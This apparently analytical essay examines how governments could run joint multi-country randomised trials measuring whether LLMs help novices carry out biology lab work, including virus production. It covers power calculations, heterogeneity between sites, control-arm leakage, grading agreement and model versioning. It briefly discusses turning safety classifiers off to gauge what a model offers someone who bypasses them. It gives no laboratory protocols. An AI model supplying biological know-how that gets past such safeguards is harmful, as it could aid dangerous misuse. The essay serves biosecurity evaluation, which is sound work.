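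The researchers based the 18.8% on a guess for each task. They expected 53% of the control arm to succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at DNA assembly and 42% at virus production, and they assumed that people who could grow cells would be more likely than others to produce the virus. The guess for cell culture was close to the actual 55.3%, but only 18% succeeded at DNA assembly and 12% at virus production. Because the primary endpoint required success at every task, these two shortfalls made the completion rate about two-thirds lower than expected.

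Even if the forecasters' lower figures of 12% and 27% had been right, the trial would have had only about 77% power.

Hong and colleagues later recalculated the power from the control arm's actual results, expressing effects as odds ratios (the odds of success in the LLM arm divided by the odds in the control arm). With 6.6% of the control arm succeeding, an odds ratio of 2 means that 12.4% of the LLM arm succeeds, and an odds ratio of 3 means 17.5%. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting the smaller effect and a 73% chance of detecting the larger one.

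### How many people a trial needs

The standard formula for comparing two success rates is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of people in each arm, p₁ is the success rate without the AI, and p₂ is the rate with it. The value of z₁ depends on how strict the test is, and is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test, which checks only whether the AI helps and gives a false positive at most one time in twenty. The value of z₂ depends on the power, and is 1.282 for 90%. With these values, (z₁ + z₂)² is about 8.56.

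Suppose the AI doubles success from 6.6% to 13.2%. The terms in square brackets are then 0.0616 + 0.1146, or 0.1762, and the squared difference is 0.066², or 0.004356. Multiplying 8.56 by 0.1762 and dividing by 0.004356 gives 347 people per arm, or 694 in all, about four and a half times as many as in the Cambridge trial.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift in points | Uplift as a ratio | People per arm |
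|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.1 | 73 |
| 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 | 116 |
| 6.6% | 33% | 26.4 | 5 | 35 |
| 6.6% | 21.6% | 15 | 3.3 | 88 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 6.6 | 2 | 347 |
| 1% | 5% | 4 | 5 | 308 |

The top row is the Cambridge plan. The trial's own figure of 75 comes from a common variant of the formula, which assumes both arms have the same success rate when estimating chance variation. All these numbers are slightly too low for rare outcomes, because Fisher's exact test, which the Cambridge researchers switched to when so few people succeeded, needs roughly a tenth more participants.

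A trial at one site could detect an uplift of 15 points, which METR's Luca Righetti used as an example of a larger effect that future trials might find. Starting from the Cambridge baseline, this would take 88 people per arm, slightly more than the Cambridge trial had. One site would be too small to detect a doubling of the baseline rate.

The bottom row shows how much the required sample size depends on the difficulty of the task. The Los Alamos researchers wanted tasks that almost nobody can complete without the AI. This makes a given gain in percentage points easier to detect, but a given ratio much harder. Detecting a fivefold uplift takes 35 people per arm if 6.6% of the control arm succeeds, and 308 if 1% does. Governments that set a halt threshold as a ratio and then choose a very hard task could commit themselves to a trial several times larger than they expected.

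Most published uplift studies are much smaller than the trials discussed above. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed one study with eight participants in each condition and another with ten. With eight people per arm and no successes in the control arm, at least four people in the AI arm would have to succeed for a one-sided exact test to reach significance at the 5% level. Both studies scored answers instead of counting passes, which provides more information per person, but neither found a significant effect or could have ruled out a moderate one.

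The required sample size also depends on whether governments worry more about false positives or false negatives. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for trials of this kind, recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, on the grounds that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. Applied as a two-sided test, this threshold raises the number of participants needed to detect a doubling from 347 to about 680 per arm. Keeping the 5% threshold but raising the power to 95%, as Vaccaro and colleagues want, takes about 440 per arm. A country with a large AI industry will probably prefer the stricter threshold, since a false positive could halt its companies' work unnecessarily. The signatories to a conditional halt would have to agree on the threshold and power before the trial, because that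 choice could change the result.

A trial must also be able to justify *not* halting. Finding no significant difference is weak reassurance if the trial had little chance of detecting one. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), advises researchers to state what an uplift study has the power to show and what it does not. Vaccaro and colleagues go further and recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the effect lies within limits set beforehand. The decision to halt depends only on the upper limit. If 6.6% of people succeed with or without the AI, a trial needs about 243 people per arm to have a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate. The Cambridge trial had about a third as many and could not rule it out.

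### What changes when the participants are in different countries

Splitting 694 people across five sites would make each site about the size of the Cambridge trial. If the uplift were the same at every site, the five together would still have 90% power to detect a doubling. Participants' skill could differ between sites without biasing the comparison, because each site would randomly assign its own participants to the two arms and compare them with each other.

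*Including random centre effects in design, analysis and presentation of multi-centre trials* (Edgar, Roberts and Sharples, 2021) distinguishes variation in outcomes from variation in the effect of treatment. If novices in one country do better than those in another whether or not they have the AI, that is variation in outcomes, and the analysis can allow for it. A simulation study, *Comparing methods to estimate treatment effects on a continuous outcome*, found that including site differences in the analysis increases power, as long as the treatment works equally well everywhere. It also recommends assigning people in small blocks, to keep the two arms balanced at every site, and avoiding very small sites.

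Variation in the uplift itself is the problem. If the AI adds 10 points in one country and 3 in another, each site's result is an accurate answer for that site but only a rough guide to the average. The variance of the pooled estimate then has two parts:

Variance = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n + τ² ÷ k

In this formula, n is the total number of people per arm across all sites, k is the number of sites, and τ is the standard deviation of true uplift across sites. Recruiting more people shrinks only the first term, so shrinking the second requires adding sites or making them more alike.

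Suppose a trial has 350 people per arm in total, the true average uplift is 6.6 percentage points, and the standard deviation between sites is 3 points. The true uplift would then be between about 1 and 12 points at 95% of sites. Sampling participants contributes 5.0 squared percentage points to the variance of the estimate. With five sites, differences between sites add 9 ÷ 5, or 1.8. The total of 6.8 gives a standard error of 2.6 points, and power falls to 81%, from about 90% if uplift were the same at every site. With two sites, the differences add 4.5 and power is 69%.

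| Number of sites | Standard error (points) | Power if τ is known | Power if τ is estimated from the sites | People per arm for 90% power, if τ is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 69% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 75% | 46% | 845 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 81% | 67% | 537 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 86% | 80% | 421 |

The last column shows that recruiting more people is a poor substitute for adding sites. Making up the lost power would take about 1.5 times as many people with five sites, and almost nine times as many with two.

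Even these figures overstate the power of a small joint trial, because they assume that τ is already known. Nobody has measured it for AI uplift, so the trial would have to estimate it from its own results. With two sites, the estimate would rest on a single comparison. Chance could put the two uplifts close enough together to make the pooled result look far too certain, or far enough apart to make it look worthless. A cautious analysis treats each site's uplift as one observation and requires stronger evidence when there are few sites. Under that analysis, the power with two sites is about 26%, which is lower than the Cambridge trial's power to detect a similar effect among its own participants. With five sites, it is about 67%.

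Governments could avoid much of this penalty by asking a narrower question. The calculation above is for a test of whether AI helps novices in general, so it treats the sites as a sample from all the places where a trial could have been run. If the signatories only want to know whether AI helped participants in their own countries on average, they can leave out the between-site term, and power returns to about 90% with any number of sites. This might be enough for an agreement that binds only the countries hosting the trial. But a government that dislikes the result could then argue that it isn't evidence about anywhere else, so the protocol should state which question the trial answers.

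Nobody knows how large τ would be. Hong and colleagues provide a little indirect evidence that it may be modest. They found no significant evidence that the benefit in cell culture depended on people's nonverbal reasoning, experience in biology or previous use of LLMs. If uplift doesn't depend much on such traits, differences between countries in who takes part might not change it much. But a trial of 153 people has little power to detect such differences, and everyone in it came from the Boston area. If τ were 6 points rather than 3, five sites would have only about 60% power even if τ were known.

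How much uplift varies between countries depends partly on how the analysts express it. Suppose an LLM doubles success everywhere, and that 4% of the control arm succeeds in one country and 10% in another. The two uplifts are identical as ratios, but they are 4 and 10 percentage points as absolute differences. A joint trial therefore has to preregister one measure, or each party will be able to pick whichever makes the sites appear to agree or disagree.

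### One protocol, or separate trials combined later

Countries could also run their own trials and combine the results later in a meta-analysis. This avoids a long negotiation over a common protocol, but it is a bad way to reach a shared conclusion.

Suppose five governments each run a trial with 70 people per arm, and the AI doubles the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% in all five countries. Each trial has about 37% power. The chance that all five reach the same conclusion is only about 11%, and in nearly all of those cases they all miss the effect. Most of the time, by chance alone, some governments would announce that the AI helps and others that they had found no significant effect, whereas a joint trial with the same 700 people would produce one result.

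Pooling the five trials afterwards could recover the lost power if they had measured the same thing. Jackson and Turner's *Power analysis for random‐effects meta‐analysis* (2017) shows that pooling always gives more power than any single study when all the studies estimate the same true effect, but may not when the true effects differ. They calculated the power of 1,991 medical meta-analyses from the Cochrane Database and found that it usually took at least five studies for pooling to give more power fairly consistently than the individual studies did.

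This also applies to a joint trial with a shared protocol. *Extending the I-squared statistic to describe treatment effect heterogeneity* sets out a statistical model for trials with several centres, in which variation in treatment effect between centres corresponds to variation between studies in a meta-analysis. A joint trial in two or three countries is therefore much like a meta-analysis of two or three studies. Jackson and Turner's threshold of five comes from medicine, where studies differ in many ways, so a trial with closely matched sites might need fewer. I would still treat five as a sensible minimum for any claim that extends beyond the host countries.

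A shared protocol should help by making τ smaller. Separate national trials would differ in their tasks, pass marks, models and training as well as in their participants. If this doubled τ from 3 points to 6, the power of five trials with a combined 350 people per arm would fall from 81% to 60%. Analysts' choices also make results differ. *Principles and Guidelines* cites research in the social and behavioural sciences in which independent teams reanalysed published data. The teams reached the same broad conclusion as the original study 74% of the time but closely matched its estimate only 34% of the time. A halt triggered when uplift exceeds a specified number would be very sensitive to such differences, and it is easier to agree on one analysis before the data exist than afterwards.

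The medical trial CRASH-2, reanalysed by Edgar and colleagues, randomly assigned 20,127 injured patients to tranexamic acid or a placebo at 271 centres in 40 countries. Each centre contributed about 74 patients on average, roughly as many as one arm of the Cambridge trial. Few hospitals could have recruited enough patients alone. CRASH-2 is good evidence that many countries can run one trial together, but much weaker evidence that they could run an uplift trial, because its design was unusually easy to use in different countries. Patients received a single dose of a drug, and the primary endpoint was death within four weeks, which means the same thing in every country. An uplift trial asks people to use a chatbot for weeks and then measures whether they can carry out delicate laboratory work.

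### Would one large site be cheaper?

If the aim is only to find more participants, enlarging a single site is the obvious alternative. The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Righetti wrote for METR that most of the costs were fixed, but his point was that adding another AI model is easy once a trial has recruited its participants. He did not break down the cost of adding people or sites. Still, a trial needs a laboratory, safety procedures, ethics approval and trained staff before the first participant arrives, and each new site would incur most of these costs again.

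Suppose, for illustration, that $1.1 million of the Cambridge budget went on setup and $0.8 million on participants, at about $5,200 each. A single site with 700 people would then cost around $4.8 million. Five sites with 140 people each would cost around $9.2 million, and would have less power to support a general claim if uplift varies between them. This overstates the difference in cost somewhat, because the later sites would not have to design the trial from scratch. Either trial would cost less than a tenth of the £100 million that the British government has given its new AI Biosecurity Lab. Cost is therefore a reason for governments to choose the number of sites carefully, but probably not to abandon joint trials.

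A large trial at a single site would be slow. The Cambridge laboratory tested 153 people in eight weeks, with a morning and an afternoon session. At that rate, testing 700 people would take five rounds, or 40 weeks. Four new frontier models came out during the Cambridge trial, so the organisers of a longer one would have to either test an outdated model or change models between rounds. Five sites working in parallel could finish in eight weeks. Harden and Friede (2018), in *Sample size calculation in multi-centre clinical trials*, name faster recruitment and more widely applicable results among the main advantages of using several centres. I think speed is the stronger argument for trials of AI models.

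Pooling countries also makes the result apply more widely, though the value of this is easy to exaggerate. With 350 people per arm, a single site would measure the uplift among its own participants with a standard error of about 2.2 points. If τ, the standard deviation of uplift across countries, is 3 points, the standard error rises to about 3.7 when the same result is used to estimate the average across countries. The trial's own data would not reveal this extra uncertainty. Spreading the participants over five sites lowers the standard error to 2.6 and shows at least roughly how much uplift varies.

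A permanent site would better suit another of Righetti's suggestions, a continuous trial, which he would consider if governments needed constant evidence. Researchers would keep recruiting new participants and observe how they do as companies release new models. Keeping one laboratory running this way would be much easier than keeping five, and researchers elsewhere could repeat the trial on a smaller scale whenever it produced an alarming result.

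Working in rounds would also avoid the mistake that made the Cambridge plan fail. Hong and colleagues assigned all 153 people at once, so they couldn't recruit more when success turned out to be rare. They now suggest larger pilot studies or longer trials. A joint trial could start at one or two sites, check the success rate across both arms combined, and then decide how many people the remaining sites need. This adds little bias as long as nobody learns which arm is ahead.

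### Getting more information from each participant

The Cambridge primary endpoint recorded only whether each person had finished all three tasks. Of the 153 people, 144 had not, including some who had barely started and others who had completed two tasks.

Hong and colleagues recovered some of this information from their step-by-step records. They used ordinal regression, a method for outcomes with a natural order, to estimate whether people with LLMs tended to get further. The probability that they did ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. Results from the same participants were almost uninformative on the primary endpoint but fairly consistent on progress.

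Recording how far each participant gets, rather than only whether they finish, can greatly reduce the number of people a trial needs. Suppose a task has five stages, about a tenth of participants finish, and the rest are spread evenly over the four earlier stages. If the AI doubles the odds of getting past any given stage, the standard formula for ordered outcomes gives about 415 people per arm for 90% power when the trial counts only finishers, and about 110 when it records the stage each person reached. The better measurement would help nearly as much as quadrupling the number of participants, and it wouldn't require adding any countries.

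The assumption that the AI helps equally at every stage may not hold. In Cambridge, the LLM arm lost its lead in DNA assembly at the last step. Each task also had a preregistered milestone, a partial success fairly late in the work, and the LLM arm did better on these in every task except virus production. An AI that helps more people start, but not finish, poses a different kind of danger from one that helps them finish. A government would struggle to defend halting an industry because novices had ordered their materials sooner. Progress through the steps is probably the best measure of *whether* an AI helps, but an agreement to halt should also require some evidence about completed work.

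Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend splitting the procedure into independent segments, so that someone who fails at one can still attempt the next with materials that the researchers provide. This would make the step-by-step results more useful, because every participant would contribute evidence on every segment. In Cambridge, participants who could not grow cells never got to try virus production, so the trial produced no evidence of whether an LLM would have helped them at that stage. Independent segments are less realistic, however, because a real novice would not be given the materials for the next step after a failure.

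Information about the participants helps a little too. In the Cambridge control arm, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Adjusting for these scores would account for some of the differences between people that would otherwise be treated as chance, which would make the estimate of the AI's effect more precise. All sites would have to give the same test before assigning anyone to an arm. The gain would be much smaller than from recording steps, but the test costs almost nothing.

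Zhang and colleagues had novices do written tasks both with and without AI. This design is less promising in a laboratory, where people would no longer be novices by the second half of the trial.

### Should an uplift trial aim for statistical power at all?

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense here because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather describe what happens, by recording the number and type of mistakes at each segment and observers' notes on how people used the AI.

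Their own study shows how such records can help. After seeing how confused people became when ChatGPT invented details of the equipment, they suggested that companies might have models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory machines. An uplift estimate of 6.6 points, however precise, would not have led anyone to that idea.

But a trial can still work when people differ, if it recruits enough of them. Random assignment tends to balance ability and motivation across the two arms, and the sample-size formula already allows for chance imbalances. Differences between settings are a stronger objection. If the average uplift were 6.6 points and τ were 6, the AI would make novices *worse* at about one site in seven, and a single average would hide this. A joint trial should therefore publish each site's result alongside the pooled one.

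The paper's alternative rule for choosing a sample size is that the group with the AI should be about as large as the inverse of the probability that a malicious user would give up after a failure. For a very determined user, with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people, which the paper justifies by the wish to observe an uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But with 100 people, there is a 37% chance of not seeing such an event even once. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 300 people, which is close to what the power calculation requires for detecting a doubling. The paper acknowledges that, other things being equal, a larger study is better.

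They are probably right to put description first for developers and regulators who want to understand how people use AI. But the party that stands to lose from a conditional halt will ask whether the result could be due to chance. Their pilot had only ten participants, too few to settle that question however carefully they were observed.

A joint trial can preregister one test and still keep detailed records at every site. This would fit the longer-term plan of using a few large experiments to find exactly where uplift occurs, then turning those moments into benchmark tests that researchers can run cheaply on each new model. The records would be difficult to analyse, and Righetti lists searching hundreds of pages for the places where an LLM gave wrong advice as an unsolved problem of these trials. Five sites would produce several times as much material, some of it in different languages,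 so the organisers would probably have to examine a random sample of transcripts from each arm and site.

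## How could participants, graders and models be shared across countries?

Researchers have so far designed most uplift trials separately, and the designs have little in common. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares published studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. One study compared 15 teams and did not name the models it tested. Another put eight people in a laboratory, and OpenAI recruited 50 experts and 50 students. Researchers also define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research organisation RAND uses it for any improvement from access to AI, while OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next.

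Sites in a joint trial can usually differ in anything that affects both arms alike, such as participants' ages. They have to match on anything that changes what the AI adds or what the organisers compare it with. They should record anything else that might matter so that analysts can check it later.

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the best evidence on where such randomised controlled trials (RCTs) go wrong. It draws on interviews in mid-2025 with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The studies had a median of 110 participants, and six were about biology. Fourteen of the interviewees worked at American institutions, so their experience is more useful for running a trial in one country than for running the same trial in several. One co-author, Shen Zhou Hong, also helped lead the Cambridge trial, so the two sources partly reflect the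 same experience. *Principles and Guidelines* adapts practices from medicine, psychology and other fields into 33 rules for these trials, but nobody has yet tested whether following them improves results.

### Who counts as a novice

The Cambridge trial accepted adults who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques and knew enough English to follow technical and safety instructions. About half came from the biological sciences.

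The same definition of a novice would let in different people in different countries. Perhaps only first-year students would qualify where biology degrees include many laboratory classes. Where teaching is mostly theoretical, someone could finish the degree and still count as a novice, but an LLM might add less for them because they already knew the theory. A joint trial could measure laboratory experience in hours rather than weeks, and recruit half the participants at every site from biology and half from other subjects. All sites should also use the same questionnaire on experience. Hong and colleagues used one with a 30-point scale, on which 84% of their participants scored ten or less.

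Language is a harder choice. If every site requires good English, all participants can use the same web pages, training and safety instructions. But in Japan or France this would select an unusually well-educated group, and the trial would reveal little about people who use the models in Japanese or French. If participants work entirely in their own languages, the trial covers more of the relevant population, but differences in the quality of web pages and models between languages will look like differences between countries. For a first joint trial, requiring everyone to read English is probably better. Participants could still search, prompt and write answers in any language, because writing a technical plan in a second language would partly test their English. The sites would record which languages they used.

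Experience with AI matters too. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends measuring AI experience and subject knowledge before assigning anyone to an arm. In a trial with fewer than 500 people, researchers would then assign participants in small blocks within each level of experience. For example, they would split each block of four experienced users, or four beginners, evenly between the two arms. This keeps the arms comparable even at a small site.

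Every site should use the same assignment procedure, and the one from Cambridge would transfer easily. There, an independent statistician generated the assignments with a program that used random numbers NIST publishes at regular intervals. The researchers had registered beforehand which numbers they would use, so nobody could generate several lists and pick a favourable one. They also published the program.

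Pay should be the same relative to local wages. Participants in Cambridge received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol. A sum that is ordinary for a student in Boston could strongly motivate one in Nairobi to finish. Differences in drop-out would affect the result because people who leave count as failures. In Cambridge, 25 of the 153 participants (16%) left early or missed too many sessions. If a third of participants left at another site, measured uplift there would be about a fifth smaller in percentage points, even if the AI helped those who stayed just as much.

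Bonuses for success imitate the motivation of someone who really wants to complete the task, but Paskov and colleagues point out that they also give the control arm a reason to cheat. Paying for attendance instead would reduce the temptation.

### What the control arm can use

RAND's guidance on evaluations, as quoted by McCaslin and colleagues, measures uplift against "status quo tools" such as internet search. This was a clear comparison when search engines returned only links. Many now put an AI-written answer above the links, so ordinary internet access already includes an LLM.

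If the organisers leave these answers on, the control group will have the tools people really use, but the comparison will differ between countries and change whenever a search company updates its product. Blocking the answers, as the Cambridge researchers did, makes the control arm less realistic but much easier to keep the same.

Blocking is the better choice for a trial that informs a conditional halt. One of the practitioners interviewed described a "boiling frog" problem, where gradual changes to the reference point hide a large change in what AI can do. Each new model might add only a little to last year's AI search, even though the total help available to a novice had grown enormously. Comparing every model with an internet without AI avoids this problem. A government might also want to know what a new model adds to the models anyone can already download. A third arm using an older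 open model could measure this, but it would require about 50% more participants.

Blocked websites could also distort comparisons between countries. Both arms in Cambridge named YouTube as their most useful resource, but some countries, such as China, block it. A control arm there would lose a resource that people elsewhere relied on, so the LLM could look more helpful because the alternatives were worse. The result might be accurate for people living in China, but it would partly reflect the country's internet restrictions. The organisers could ask the host government to unblock the same websites for the laboratory, or give both arms at every site the same library of instructional videos.

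A central team should keep one list of blocked AI services and update it for all sites at once, because new services appear constantly. Local websites can vary, as long as they don't include AI. In Cambridge, the researchers also blocked email and messaging so that participants could not ask an expert for help. They supplied the laptops and phones used during sessions and recorded what people did on them with monitoring software.

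None of this stops someone from asking a chatbot at home. An interviewee contrasted uplift studies with drug trials, in which people in the control group usually can't get hold of the drug. If some of the control arm use AI, and some of the AI arm don't, the measured uplift shrinks:

Measured uplift = true uplift × (1 − c − d)

Here c is the share of the control arm who use AI and d is the share of the AI arm who don't. The formula assumes that people who use AI get the full average benefit in either arm.

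Suppose an LLM doubles the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, and a fifth of the control arm secretly use one. The control arm's success rate rises to 7.9%, so the measured uplift falls from 6.6 percentage points to 5.3, and the ratio of the two arms' success rates falls from 2 to 1.67. The trial would then need about 576 people per arm instead of 347 for 90% power.

Unequal leakage is worse for a joint trial. If 5% of the control arm use AI in one country and 40% do in another, a true uplift of 6.6 points in both countries will look like 6.3 points in the first and 4.0 in the second. A government could easily mistake the gap for a real national difference.

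The practitioners suggested separating the arms through staggered schedules or dispersed recruitment, which also makes it harder for participants to share what a chatbot told them. In Cambridge, the two arms worked in separate spaces. The practitioners also suggested an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to using AI without losing pay, although some may still not. All sites should ask the same question about AI use in the same anonymous way, or the countries' leakage rates won't be comparable.

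Removing people who broke the rules can bias the results, since those who cheat may be the most determined participants. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends first comparing everyone in the arm to which they were assigned, then estimating the effect on people who followed their assignment. In the example above, the second estimate would be the measured 5.3 points divided by 0.8, which recovers the original 6.6. Its accuracy depends on how well the number of people who cheated is estimated.

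### Giving every site the same model

Paskov and colleagues rated nine problems with uplift studies by how specific they are to LLMs. The only problem to receive the highest rating was that the AI system can change during the trial without the researchers knowing. An interviewee preparing a cybersecurity study noticed that public models could run code and install software. Later, supposedly the same model refused far more often, and the earlier version was no longer available.

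If a model changes for everyone on the same day during a trial, the comparison between arms remains fair, but the result describes a mixture of two systems. A joint trial has another risk because companies sometimes release products region by region. Participants in one country could then use a better model for several weeks, and the analysts would mistake the difference between models for a difference between countries.

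The Cambridge researchers deliberately let the set of models change, adding GPT-5 six weeks into the trial, and let participants choose freely among three companies' models. OpenAI's models produced about 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. This was a sensible way to study what the leading models offered together. But in a joint trial, a site that opened six weeks late would have had GPT-5 from the first day, and participants in different countries might have preferred different companies' models.

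A joint trial should therefore use one version of one model, or a fixed set, throughout. New models would have to wait for the next round. Companies might have already replaced the tested model by the time the result was published, but the parties to a conditional halt would at least know which model the result was about.

One of the two main ways to give several countries the same model is to send each a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Nobody can change such a copy from outside, but it is easier to steal, and few companies would hand over the weights of their best models. Identical weights don't guarantee identical behaviour, because behaviour also depends on the software and instructions, as the Network's 2024 pilot showed.

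Alternatively, the company can run the model and let the sites connect to it, as happened in Cambridge. This gives access to stronger models but makes the trial depend on the company's promise not to change anything. The practitioners wanted companies to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study, label each version clearly, and provide access through secure research environments. In a joint trial, all sites could connect through one gateway that applies the same settings, standing instructions and tools and keeps the same logs. Export controls may limit who can use the gateway.

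The organisers could check the promise with a test that needs no participants. Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to include a condition in which the AI works alone, mainly to show whether people add anything to the model's own answers. Testing the model alone could also help to detect changes. Each week, every site would ask the model a fixed set of harmless questions, repeating each one several times because answers vary by chance. If the score dropped at only one site, the organisers would know something there had changed.

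Every site must use the same setting for the safety classifiers, either on or off. Leaving them on shows what the product gives an ordinary user, while turning them off shows what the model could do for someone who got past them. The results with classifiers off are more relevant to a halt on training, because classifiers can fail and companies can change them. Turning them off does not remove refusals that the company trained into the model, so sites should record any refusals and the language in which they occurred. Under the STREAM standard, which McCaslin and colleagues wrote mainly for benchmark tests, reports should state the exact model version, the active safeguards and the elicitation methods. A joint trial would need to report all three for each site.

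The interface can also affect the result. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that both arms use the same screen layout, with the AI features disabled for the control arm. At Los Alamos, Romero-Severson and colleagues found that a relatively unpolished interface for video and voice worsened some of their problems with the AI. A few novices at each site should therefore try the interface before the trial starts.

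Training is the last part of elicitation. The four-hour course in Cambridge taught participants how to prompt, use images and documents, and deal with invented answers. It used generic exercises and did not favour any company's model. All sites could use the same course in translation, with the same short test at the end.

The right course length depends on what governments want to know. One interviewee complained that people confuse how well people can use AI now with how well they could use it after a few more years of practice. A trial with a short course comes closer to measuring the first, and one with a long course comes closer to measuring the second. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest varying training where possible. A joint trial could do this by giving a longer course to a randomly chosen half of the AI arm at every site. If one country gave everyone the longer course and another the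 shorter one, nobody could separate the effect of training from the effect of the country.

### Grading the results

Instrument readings are the easiest results to share, but they still need a common standard. In Cambridge, the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production. On the second day, they also made it easier to move on from the warm-up exercise, because few people were passing it. If every site in a joint trial made its own adjustments, the countries would soon be running different tasks.

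Trained staff at every site should therefore complete the tasks beforehand, using the same materials as the participants, and measure identical reference samples to check the instruments. The organisers would then set one pass mark for all sites. If they had to change it later, they would change it everywhere and report the results under both the old and the new standard, as *Principles and Guidelines* advises. The sites can use different brands of equipment if the readings agree. One laboratory could also do some of the measurements for every site. The Cambridge participants sent their DNA to an outside company, which returned the sequence within 24 hours, though sending samples across borders would take longer.

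Written plans need expert graders. A central panel would apply one standard, but it might be the standard of one country's scientists, and every plan would have to be in a language the panel reads. Local panels can read the original plans, but some may be stricter than others. In crossed grading, experts from at least two countries grade each plan independently, which takes more work but shows how much the countries' standards differ.

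Grading that is too strict or too lenient can distort the measured uplift even when graders don't know which arm an answer came from. Suppose 20% of the control arm and 40% of the AI arm write adequate plans, a difference of 20 percentage points and a ratio of 2. Graders who wrongly fail half of the adequate plans would pass 10% and 20%, which halves the difference but leaves the ratio at 2. Graders who recognise every adequate plan but wrongly pass a tenth of the inadequate ones would pass 28% and 46%, which reduces the difference to 18 points and the ratio to 1.64.

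The sites can measure how well their graders agree with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement by chance. Suppose one grader from country A and one from country B each mark the same 100 plans:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 20 | 5 |
| A fails | 15 | 60 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 plans. But A passes 25% of them and B passes 35%, so they would sometimes agree even if they marked at random. By chance, both would pass 0.25 × 0.35, or 8.75%, and both would fail 0.75 × 0.65, or 48.75%. This makes 57.5% in total. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

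κ = (0.80 − 0.575) ÷ (1 − 0.575) = 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so 0.53 is much less reassuring than "80% agreement".

The gap is wider when success is rare, as it was in Cambridge. Suppose the graders mark 100 plans. Both pass the same two, each passes three that the other fails, and both fail the remaining 92. They agree on 94% of plans, but chance alone would produce 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.37. Reporting only the 94% would hide the fact that they agreed on just two of the eight plans that at least one of them passed.

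A joint trial should publish each country's pass rates for the shared plans as well as kappa, because kappa doesn't show which grader is stricter. In the table, B passed 15 plans that A failed, while A passed only 5 that B failed, so B was more lenient. The graders could fix much of this difference by discussing examples and agreeing on what counts as adequate. If each had passed ten plans that the other failed, the problem would more likely be a vague marking guide.

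When graders give scores rather than pass-or-fail marks, as on the UK AI Security Institute's ten-point scale, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is more suitable. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between answers rather than between graders. *Principles and Guidelines* gives an ICC above 0.70 as an example of a minimum standard. It also recommends practice sessions before grading starts and checks for gradual changes in how strictly graders mark.

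Translation can distort grades. A translator may fix an error in a plan or introduce one, and a translated plan may read differently from one written in English. Bilingual experts could check whether translation changed the grades by grading a random sample of plans in the original language, without seeing the first grades.

The graders' blinding could also easily fail. Removing names and mixing the answers, as *Principles and Guidelines* advises, won't hide the style of text that an LLM partly wrote. The organisers could make that style less obvious by asking for short entries on a form rather than an essay. They could also test the blinding by asking graders to guess which arm each answer came from. If the arms are equal in size and graders guess correctly much more than half the time, the blinding has probably failed, although better answers from the AI arm could also help them guess.

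### An illustrative specification for three countries

In an illustrative trial, three countries would each recruit 252 people, or 756 in all. This would give about 90% power to detect a doubling from 6.6%, but the result would apply only to participants in those countries. No institute has proposed this design, and a real trial would need a rehearsal to set the numbers.

| Element | Same at every site | May vary | Record |
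|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | At most 40 hours of laboratory work; able to read English; half from biology | Age, university, other subjects | Schooling, languages, AI experience |
| Assignment | One program; blocks of four by AI experience | Time of session | Drop-outs in each arm |
| Pay | 1.5 times the local student wage, for attendance | Amount in local currency | Attendance |
| Control arm | Same blocked AI services; supplied laptops; no messaging | Local websites without AI | Pages visited; admitted AI use |
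| Model | One version and gateway; same tools; classifiers off | Language of prompts | Version, refusals, weekly test scores |
| Training | Four-hour course and final test, before assignment | Language of examples | Test scores |
| Laboratory tasks | Materials, pass marks, reference samples | Brand of equipment | Readings and any changes to pass marks |
| Written plans | Form, marking guide, two graders from different countries | Language of the original | Both grades, agreement, guesses about the arm |

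The three sites start in the same week and run for eight weeks. Each site is about two-thirds larger than the Cambridge trial, so a country with a smaller laboratory would have to run its part of the trial in two rounds, using the same model in both.

The primary endpoint comes from the laboratory tasks, which are assessed with instruments. Each participant also submits a written plan, which is a secondary outcome. Graders from each pair of countries grade 252 plans, 84 from each site, so agreement can be estimated separately for each pair. When two graders disagree about whether a plan passes, an expert from the third country decides.

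Each country would have to grade 504 plans. At 20 minutes each, this would take 168 hours, or just over a week's work for four experts. If graders disagreed on a fifth of the plans, resolving the disagreements would add about 17 hours per country. The rehearsal would take extra time, since the graders would mark a set of practice plans, discuss their differences, and repeat this with new plans until their scores reached an ICC of 0.70.

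## Which export controls would a joint trial face?

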